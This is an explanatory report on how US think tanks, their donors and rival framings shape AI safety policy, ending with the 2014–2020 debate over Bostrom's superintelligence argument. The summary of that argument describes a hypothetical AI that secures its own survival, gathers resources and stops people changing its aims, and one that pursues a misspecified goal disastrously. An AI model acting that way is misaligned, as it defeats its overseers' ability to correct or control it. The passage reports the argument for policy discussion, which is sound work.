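# Think Tanks of Left, Right and Centre in the Making of US AI Safety Policy

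## What think tanks do and how their influence is judged

Think tanks are organisations that produce policy research and advice to influence government. Most in the United States are nonprofits. Since about 2014, a growing number have worked on AI safety, which concerns whether the most capable general-purpose AI models (called frontier AI) could contribute to mass death, vast damage or a loss of human control, and what government should do about it. Writers on the subject call these outcomes catastrophic risks, and the most extreme of them existential risks.

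Think tanks disagree about AI safety policy, and not always along party lines. Libertarians at the Cato Institute, defence analysts at RAND and critics of the technology industry at the AI Now Institute have all joined a debate that has covered President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Supporters and critics credit think tanks with great influence over such decisions. The claim is hard to check because think tanks pass no laws and usually work alongside many other people who want the same thing.

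### Think tanks and their neighbours

James McGann, who spent much of his career classifying think tanks, reviewed scholars' attempts to define them in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016) and found no consensus. Counts therefore depend on the definition used. A 1996 directory listed 1,212 organisations that resembled think tanks, but Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, counted only 306. He included only independent nonprofits that speak for no particular interest, which excluded all 625 university-affiliated centres and many other organisations. McGann would include the university centres. People in AI policy also routinely call one such centre, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank.

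Several kinds of organisation resemble think tanks but do different work. An advocacy group campaigns or lobbies for set positions. The Future of Life Institute, for example, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. A trade association speaks for its member companies, as TechNet does for technology firms. University centres, such as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, employ academics whose careers depend more on publishing in journals than on briefing a committee before a vote. A political action committee raises and spends money on elections. AI investors and executives launched one, Leading the Future, in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation.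 Think tanks with the usual charitable tax status may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only within limits.

Rich argues persuasively that think tanks care so much about looking independent because they have no constituency of voters and lose standing if officials stop believing their research. AARP, the association of older Americans, also publishes research, but its influence comes mainly from its millions of members who vote. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz takes a harsher view of think tanks. In a 2012 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he argued that their experts, pulled between sponsors, politicians and journalists, tend to produce simplified and sometimes pseudo-scientific work.

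### A map of the institutes

McGann and the political scientist Kent Weaver sort think tanks by how they work. Academic think tanks, including the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), hire people with strong scholarly credentials and largely let them choose their own subjects. Government agencies pay contract researchers, such as RAND, to answer questions for them. Advocacy think tanks, among them the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, start from an ideology and write short papers on issues before Congress. Clients can interfere with the findings of contract research. McGann cites a 1995 case in which the US Agency for International Development paid for a study of its programmes in South Africa, disliked one conclusion, and withheld the study until that conclusion was removed.

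By political leaning and subject, the institutes most visible in the AI safety debate fall roughly as follows.

| Position | Institutes | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian and free-market | Cato Institute; R Street Institute | Limited government, the costs of regulation |
| Conservative | Heritage Foundation; AEI; Institute for Family Studies | Free enterprise and defence; for the last, marriage and children |
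| Centre-right technology | Foundation for American Innovation | Innovation, capable government, national strength |
| National security | RAND; CSET; Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Weapons, defence, rivalry with China |
| Centrist and centre-left | Brookings; Third Way | Broad public policy; moderate Democratic politics |
| Progressive | AI Now Institute; Data & Society | Corporate power, labour, surveillance, discrimination |

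Several of these labels are open to dispute. "National security" describes a subject and doesn't indicate party. CNAS describes itself as bipartisan, though its two founders had served in the Clinton administration. Many conservatives would place Brookings on the left. Cato's scholars mostly reject the word "conservative" and disagree with conservatives on immigration and drugs. AI Now and Data & Society call themselves research institutes, though under a strict definition some of AI Now's work is advocacy. A think tank can also be independent without being neutral. McGann classes Heritage as autonomous, because no single donor or agency controls it, and also as an advocacy institute.

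Brookings and AEI take no institutional positions, so a paper from either represents only its author's views, and two colleagues may publish opposite views of the same bill. Heritage, by contrast, expects its staff to speak with one voice. It can therefore be accurate to write that Heritage opposes a bill, but it is usually inaccurate to write that Brookings does.

### Channels of influence

Publication is think tanks' oldest channel of influence, but not obviously their strongest. Brookings scholars used to joke that college students read the books they wrote for policymakers. Short briefs timed to a debate circulate more widely. Rich counted references in the *Washington Post* to research on welfare reform during the first four months of 2002, when Congress was reconsidering the policy. He found twelve to the work of four think tanks and two to that of four universities with well-known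 welfare scholars. The numbers are small, and Rich calls them a crude indication, but they fit the pattern of think tanks marketing their work harder than academics do.

Analysts also testify before committees, which puts their arguments on the official record and gives legislators an expert to cite. Some draft definitions, amendments or whole model bills that congressional aides can adapt. Others move into government, temporarily or permanently. Brookings did both in the 1970s, when its staff helped design the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, and Alice Rivlin, one of Brookings's principal economists, became the agency's first director.

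Polls and coalition letters work differently, since neither depends much on research. An institute can use a poll to tell a nervous legislator that voters support its position. The signatures on a coalition letter usually matter more than the argument, especially when they come from groups that seldom agree.

### Agenda setting and framing

Think tanks compete for very little attention from lawmakers. Agenda setting means getting a problem or a remedy onto the list that lawmakers seriously consider. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the best-known account of it, John Kingdon's, which describes three streams that flow more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work up proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from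 organised groups. Now and then, after an accident or a change of government, the streams meet and a "policy window" opens briefly. Policy entrepreneurs, people who push a favoured solution, try to join the streams before the window shuts. A think tank's natural role is to have a usable proposal ready when the window opens.

An idea that reaches the agenda may still not be adopted. Later scholars split Kingdon's policy window into one for reaching the agenda and another for the decision, where vetoes and party numbers matter more. Policy entrepreneurs who lose in one forum may also take the issue to another, which political scientists call venue shopping. In AI policy, the obvious alternatives are Congress and the state legislatures.

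Kingdon thought researchers stayed at the edge of the final bargaining and changed policy slowly, by altering the general climate of ideas. Rich disagrees, at least about recent decades, and argues that many think-tank experts now act as advocates and take a direct part in policy fights. Both can be right about different institutes. But slow influence leaves few traces in any particular law, so anyone who studies only statutes will miss most of it.

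Part of a think tank's work is framing issues. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account in *Framing*, published in 1993 and republished in Danish as Entman (2015). To frame an issue, he argues, is to select some aspects of it and make them prominent in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22 percent did. In another study that Entman cites, a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when interviewers presented the matter as one of civil rights, and supported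 compulsory testing when they presented it as one of public health. These findings are a reason to check the wording of any poll that a think tank has paid for.

For AI risk, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, distinguish three framings, each with a remedy attached:

- Existential risk. AI that surpasses people may escape control and destroy them, so governments should restrict or halt its development, by international agreement if possible.
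- Accelerationism. Technology is the source of nearly everything good, so regulation is the danger.
- Critical scholarship. The harms that matter are present ones, such as surveillance, biased decisions and exploited labour, and the people affected should be able to refuse a system altogether.

Oldenburg and Papyshev took one manifesto for each framing, which sharpens the contrasts but gives little indication of how many people hold each view. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a similar list with a fourth entry, a "balanced" narrative that gives weight to several risks. Bristow and colleagues object to sorting people into camps at all. The supposed rivals are people worried about present harms and people worried about runaway AI. They disagree about how likely runaway AI is but support many of the same policies.

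Washington has also framed AI policy as a race with China, which these lists leave out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this framing through AI companies' submissions to the federal government, where OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". When leadership in AI is treated as a matter of national survival, a safety rule can seem to help a rival. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds a related "AI nationalism", in which witnesses presented innovation as the American way. At one hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. But the security framing can equally support controls. For example, the fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a security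 argument for testing it. Child protection is another framing, with its own remedies, and it appeals to conservatives.

Framing also removes options from debate. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by state policy committees and found that they treated AI as unavoidable and its dangers as manageable, so they hardly discussed slowing or refusing it. Public concern does not necessarily widen the range of options. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention to AI on social media shifted congressional attention when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics.

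### Four tests of influence

Think tanks' own accounts are a poor guide to their influence. The head of one Canadian institute told Abelson, in *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, that measuring impact was "virtually impossible", while directors courting donors claim enormous influence and point to citations, downloads and committee appearances. Abelson objects that these are outputs, whereas an outcome is a decision by someone in government. Researchers at the Center for Global Development (CGD) accept that policy impact may be impossible to measure but still rank think tanks by public profile, arguing that ideas need an audience before they can work. Public profile is a reasonable measure of potential influence, but it cannot show that a given clause in a law came from a given institute.

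To judge influence, political scientists use process tracing, in which they follow a decision step by step and look for the links between cause and result. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) lists what such studies examine, including a group's access to decision-makers, the decision-makers' responses, and how far the outcome reflects what the group wanted. Adapted to think tanks, the method consists of four questions.

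1. Did the idea appear in the institute's work before officials took it up?
2. Did it reach the people who drafted the text?
3. Does the final text match it?
4. Would the same thing have happened anyway?

Some of this evidence carries more weight than the rest. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* distinguishes "hoop" tests, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, from "smoking-gun" tests, which confirm a claim if it passes. Timing is a hoop test for the claim that an institute originated a proposal. If the institute first published the proposal after officials had drafted it, the institute did not originate it in print, though it may have usefully defended it later. Publishing before officials drafted it proves little, since many other people may have had the idea sooner.

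Evidence of access might be a meeting record, an email, or an author who now works in the drafting office. A gap in the record is weak evidence against influence because much lobbying happens in private, and Dür warns against treating a lack of proof as proof that there was no influence. Interviews help, but lobbyists overstate their role and officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them.

A match between a think tank's paper and a policy is more convincing evidence of influence when the shared detail is unusual. Many people in Washington may favour "testing", so a peculiar definition or numerical threshold that appears in both documents is much stronger evidence. Matches on small details can matter too. Dür criticises a study of an oil companies' forum for this reason. The forum had succeeded in blocking a European compensation fund for pollution and pushing decisions to the international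 level, but the researcher judged it not very influential because it had affected only technical questions. In a law on frontier AI, a technical threshold can decide which companies the law covers.

People most often skip the last question. The website On Think Tanks observes that attempts to measure influence rarely ask what would have happened without the institute's study. Public opinion, a company's lobbyists or a senator's own convictions may have been enough to produce the same decision. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) notes that researchers know little about groups that get what they want without active lobbying. Influence can also be underestimated, because an institute that lost may have prevented something it would have liked even less. Nobody can rerun the decision, so any answer is a judgement of probability. John Hamre, a head of the Center for Strategic and International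 Studies, compared the problem to a paternity dispute with no DNA test, in a remark that On Think Tanks quotes from a book by Murray Weidenbaum.

Comparing many places makes influence somewhat easier to judge. *Think Tanks*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, compared US states over time and found that free-market institutes had influenced several of the eight economic policies they targeted, but that political lobby groups had a far larger effect. This is only one study, and it covers economic policy, but it suggests a sensible starting assumption for AI policy is that think tanks have some influence, usually less than well-funded lobby groups.

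### Premise, measure, opponent

Think tanks can exert influence more easily together, and rival institutes do sometimes take the same side. They may agree on a premise, for example that frontier AI poses a catastrophic risk, but disagree about the remedy. They may also support the same measure for different reasons. One analyst supports incident reporting, a legal duty to tell government about serious safety failures, because officials need early warning of an attack, and another because it is milder than licensing. Sometimes they agree only in opposing a bill, which some think too weak and others too intrusive, and they have no reason to keep working together once it fails.

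When people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it, legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, hoping to get researchers on present harms and researchers on long-term dangers to work together. They argue that it suits cases where a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement will not be resolved soon. Their main precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters could accept a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

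Stix and Maas also argue from the history of science policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA, and a united community of experts helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, whereas a public quarrel in the early 2000s hurt the field of nanotechnology. Three cases cannot establish that unity made the difference. Stix and Maas were also writing about scholars who all wanted AI governed responsibly, and Cato and AI Now start much further apart. Disagreements that were set aside may also return when an agency has to apply a rule. Two institutes can both endorse a duty to report "serious" incidents and then find that one meant a stolen model and the other a wrongful arrest.

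## Who pays for think-tank work on AI

Think tanks earn little from their publications and depend on donations, grants and contracts. The largest publicly traceable sums for AI work come from philanthropists worried about catastrophic risk, though most of that money seems to go to technical research and training, and much less to policy institutes. Technology companies spend heavily in Washington, but their gifts to think tanks are harder to trace than their lobbying. Older foundations and wealthy families on the left and right, who helped build many of the institutes, also fund some AI work.

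### Safety philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder by a wide margin. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It began funding AI safety in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

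Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a separate figure for technical research, $157 million in 2025 against $46 million in 2024, but neither document gives one for policy. Policy spending can't be calculated by subtracting the other categories from the published grant total either. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors kept by a small grant-making platform, counts $324 million of grants for 2025 in the public database of Coefficient's main AI fund. That is less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed to technical work, security and training, and the database omits some large grants. Manifund's headline figure for 2025, $409 million, includes a second Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks.

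In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards and international agreements, received $11.5 million over two years, according to the grant notice copied in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. That is large for a policy grant. *Request for Proposals*, a listing of Coefficient's call for AI governance projects, puts the usual range at $200,000 to $2 million a year. By comparison, Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for technical alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. These few grants can't establish an exact ratio, but they suggest that policy work costs the funder far less than research on the models themselves. Coefficient's grants to RAND, CSET and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places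 fellows in government, are part of the history of the 2023 executive order.

Other safety donors are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 by Manifund's estimate, and once set a target of $200 million for 2026. Its appeal, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, lists US policy advocacy among the "underfunded" areas that its AI team supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started, gave $35 million in 2025 and expected to give $64 million in 2026. Tallinn wants to restrict AI directly, through liability laws, speed limits, veto committees and off-switches, so the fund is more openly committed to particular remedies than most donors.

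Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient supplied 72 percent. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share is 54 percent. These totals count some money twice, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Coefficient's share also understates the dependence on one household, because Moskovitz also paid $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

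The newest large donor on the list is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026 for what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants. By November it had published no list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include think tanks.

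### Companies and their investors

Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress that year, according to the campaign-finance group Issue One, as cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million.

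No similar rule covers gifts to think tanks, though some institutes disclose them voluntarily. Brookings lists its donors by size of gift each year, and its articles on technology often carry a note that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon support the institution. But most of these gifts are general, and Brookings may spend them on anything from tax policy to the Middle East. Even a complete list of what Google, Meta and Microsoft give to institutes would not show how much pays for work on AI.

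OpenAI's grants of August 2026 are easier to follow because the company announced them as AI grants. *PPI in Semafor* (2026), published by the Progressive Policy Institute, lists recipients including AEI, the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Progressive Policy Institute itself, which is close to moderate Democrats. Some of the support came as credits for OpenAI's models. AEI's grant is for a joint project with the liberal Urban Institute on how AI disrupts American work, and all the projects are meant to "promote economic opportunity and societal resilience", Semafor reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said such organisations could serve as "laboratories of democracy". The company chose grantees from both sides of politics and subjects on which it has less to lose than on, say, licensing or liability.

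Company money is hardest to trace when it goes to advocacy groups. Build American AI, a campaign group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the group's director, Nathan Leamer, told a reporter in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". But OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* contrasts the company with technology firms that start or fund political action committees, and describes donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as personal. Without a donor list, outsiders can't confirm whether OpenAI funded Build American AI.

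### Older donors on the right and left

Ideological donors built several of the institutes long before AI became a political subject. The brewer Joseph Coors provided much of the money to start Heritage in 1973, and Charles Koch helped found Cato in 1977. Such donors usually support an institute's whole programme, so they influence its AI work mostly through the outlook of the staff it hires.

Conservative money specifically for AI is recent. In November 2025 the America First Policy Institute (2025), founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, announced an AI initiative of more than $10 million over three years. It called this the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy, workforce development and technology leadership. If so, the movement's largest effort was smaller than Coefficient's two-year grant to a single safety-minded think tank. The gap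 narrowed in March 2026, when a coalition that included Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies said it would spend at least eight figures that year to win tougher AI rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). But that money was for lobbying, advertising and public campaigns, and little of it may reach researchers.

On the left, the Ford and MacArthur foundations have long paid for work on surveillance, discrimination and labour. Since October 2025 they have also belonged to Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities. Catastrophic risk is a small part of these donors' work. The Packard Foundation, another member, gave $450,000 over two years to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss the dangers, according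 to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Progressive institutes do not always start with money from progressive donors, and Data & Society began with a gift from Microsoft.

### What donors and institutes disclose

American charities report their large donors to the tax authorities but may keep the names from the public. Private foundations, however, must publish their grants, so a reader can often learn more about a think tank's AI funding from the donor than from the think tank itself.

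| Institute | Leaning | AI-related money on the public record | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Centrist and centre-left | General gifts from technology companies | Donors' names and size bands, but not the part spent on AI |
| AEI | Conservative | OpenAI grant in 2026, for a project with the Urban Institute | OpenAI announced the grant and its subject |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Centre-left | OpenAI grant in 2026 | OpenAI announced it and the institute repeated the news on its website |
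| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Focused on AI risk | $11.5 million over two years from Coefficient Giving | The funder published the amount and purpose |
| Institute for Progress | Nonpartisan, in favour of faster technological progress | Early support from Coefficient Giving | The funder acknowledges it |
| America First Policy Institute | Conservative, allied with President Trump | Its own initiative of more than $10 million | The sum and aims, but not the donors |

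Transparent donors' records also have gaps. As of November 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient's public database didn't include the $160 million for Resolution, which Coefficient had announced months earlier. Anyone who relies on the database alone will underestimate how much money the largest source of safety funding provides.

### Whom donors choose and what they ask for

A donor who likes an argument can find and fund more people who already believe it. Open Philanthropy stated this aim quite openly in an early grant of $400,000 to the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, for seminars on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, which copies the grant notice, the seminars could help "identify and empower influential experts", a key part of the funder's AI policy strategy. Experts chosen this way may write exactly what they think, but the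 balance of opinion that a congressional aide hears can still change, because experts with other views have less money and fewer colleagues.

Donors also choose topics. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals excluded work that was not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risk, which would rule out most studies of biased hiring software. Coefficient Giving told applicants that strong candidates might hold views quite different from those of its staff, but that familiarity with the staff's general perspective would probably help. OpenAI steered its grantees towards jobs and resilience, and also left the answers to the researchers.

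Accusing a funder of buying a conclusion is more serious and requires different evidence. In one clear case, the US aid agency suppressed a finding about South Africa in 1995, but pressure is seldom so visible. Researchers who hope to have their funding renewed may soften a paper without anyone asking them to.

Dates can help to distinguish these possibilities. If an author published the same view before the grant, the donor probably selected the author for it. If an institute takes up a new subject after a grant but reaches conclusions as varied as before, the money changed the topic. If those who received the money suddenly change their conclusion while colleagues without it keep their views, that would suggest the donor bought the new conclusion, and a contract that lets the donor approve drafts would strengthen the case. Brookings and AEI, whose scholars speak only for themselves, are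 good places to make this comparison. Another useful test is whether donors renew grants after a grantee attacks their position. The documents from Coefficient and OpenAI are good evidence that donors select people and topics. They contain no sign that either funder bought a conclusion, but grant announcements are unlikely to reveal this.

### The search for right-of-centre grantees

The selection of conservative grantees has been especially contentious. Around the end of 2024, as Republicans prepared to take control of the White House and both houses of Congress, the staff who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants said they had looked for years for right-of-centre policy groups that could reduce catastrophic AI risk, but had found only a few good enough to recommend. They said donors had millions of dollars ready for such work, and perhaps tens of millions, so money was not the obstacle.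 They acknowledged that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. But they could recommend those groups to other donors, and Good Ventures did pay for work that reached Republicans, including Horizon's fellowships.

Some people in the safety movement disagreed. One critic argued that Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance discouraged people from founding conservative groups at all. The critic also thought Open Philanthropy's staff didn't know most of the people who could do the work. The staff disputed the estimate, particularly for AI policy, and asked for names.

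Both explanations fit the small number of grants. If conservatives expected the main donor to refuse them, few would apply, and the staff would see a real shortage of good proposals. Choosing between the explanations would require knowing who applied, whom the staff rejected and how often other donors took up a referral, but funders rarely publish this information. Good Ventures, the main donor, has become slightly less dominant. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025.

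Safety funders have since brought in people with experience on the right. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, would run its US AI policy grants. He had previously worked at the free-market R Street and Mercatus Center, and at the Progressive Policy Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine organisations, including the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, to comment on disputed grants, though they can't approve or veto any. These appointments may help conservative applicants, but they are not grants to conservative groups.

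The largest recent effort to reach Republicans came from Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit that wants AI safeguards, rather than from a think tank. In July 2026 it started a $15 million project to support Republicans who favour such safeguards. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that more than $7 million would go on advertisements for politicians including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, and that the group would also poll conservatives on AI. It planned to support about a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors, and members who had helped keep preemption (the overriding of state AI laws by federal law) out of the annual defence bill. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who co-founded the group, complained that AI companies had spent millions "telling Washington that any guardrail is an attack on innovation". Only the polling resembles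 think-tank work. The rest of the project rewards politicians who already agree and does little to produce the conservative policy research that Open Philanthropy's staff said they couldn't find.

Public First Action is also the centre of one of two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and it doesn't have to name its other donors. The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework that would block stricter state rules. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports gifts to it of $12.5 million each from Brockman, his wife Anna, and the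 venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By the autumn, AI companies and their leading executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A think tank that gave Democrats and Republicans opposite reasons for its policy would soon lose the trust of both, but a super PAC doesn't need a consistent argument about AI, because it only needs its candidate to win and to remember who helped. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Both networks have helped Representative Byron Donalds of Florida.

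### The charge of capture

Each side in the AI debate accuses the other of speaking for its donors. OpenAI subpoenaed several small advocacy groups that had opposed its move towards a for-profit structure, and its lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups, replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe "that we are an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin's sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because donors can choose to fund sincere people. The same is true of economists and free-market scholars who take company money, and few of them would accept that a grant disproves their argument. Critics of the safety movement also warn that so much money from so few donors gives those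 donors too large a voice, a complaint that became important in the fights over federal law in 2025 and 2026.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that working on guardrails for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy to play", because government moves more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. This is a fair case for having such donors, but it doesn't answer the objection that one of them is much larger than the rest. Open Philanthropy's staff had earlier responded to doubts about their independence by collecting examples of staff and grantees publicly criticising frontier AI companies. The list at first included two journalists whom the organisation had never funded. Even the corrected list showed only that some grantees felt free to speak, and the staff themselves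 called it a convenience sample.

Much safety money now depends on the success of the companies the rules would govern. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next large increase in funding to the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already heavily exposed to AI, so that a crash in AI companies' value would shrink safety budgets too. Such donors could gain from rules that suit the companies whose shares they hold, but they might equally support rules that cost them money, and nobody can tell which from the size of a gift.

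In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that its policy funding would stay independent of any financial interest. The shares go to a charity that distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The promise covers only those investments, so an Anthropic employee who gives through Coefficient may still own Anthropic shares. The Astralis Foundation, a smaller safety donor, goes further and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit, and it works mainly in Europe and Asia.

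## The first dispute over AI risk, 2014 to 2020

Coefficient Giving made its first AI safety grants after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the subject to public attention. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that machines far more capable than people could destroy humanity, and that researchers should start on the problem long before anyone could build one. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, which is partly why Washington heard of it.

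### Bostrom's argument

A review by Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, sets out the reasoning, which comes down to five steps.

1. Machines could come to exceed people at nearly everything. Engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, and they can't do that with a brain.
2. The last stretch could be quick. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. Once a system does AI research itself, the effort grows with its ability, and one project might pull far ahead of all others.
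3. Intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass.
4. Very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. Whatever a machine wants, it will get more of it by surviving, acquiring resources and stopping people from changing its aims. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.
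5. People are bad at specifying what they want. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI, told to keep people safe and happy, that put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Bostrom concluded that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. His argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, a point many of its critics in Washington missed.

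Researchers objected most to the second step. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, which innovators all over the world improve, so no single project could race ahead. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI research might hit a "wall" of complexity. He later testified at a Senate hearing on AI regulation in July 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Brundage thought the book had shown that the risk deserved research, but found it thin on what governments should do.

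An open letter then brought a milder version of the worry to mainstream scientists. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for more research on making AI do what people want, and mentioned neither extinction nor regulation. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January 2015. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including the founders of DeepMind, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and has never accepted Bostrom's conclusion. Musk gave $10 million for such research.

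### The Luddite Award

The first organised reply from a Washington think tank came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonpartisan institute that promotes innovation and economic growth. It began with a public debate on 30 June 2015. Krakovna (2015) noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* that two of the five panellists, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, held grants from the Future of Life Institute. The speakers' estimates of when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, according to ITIF's summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed that safety work should start at once, but warned that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research money or cause a backlash.

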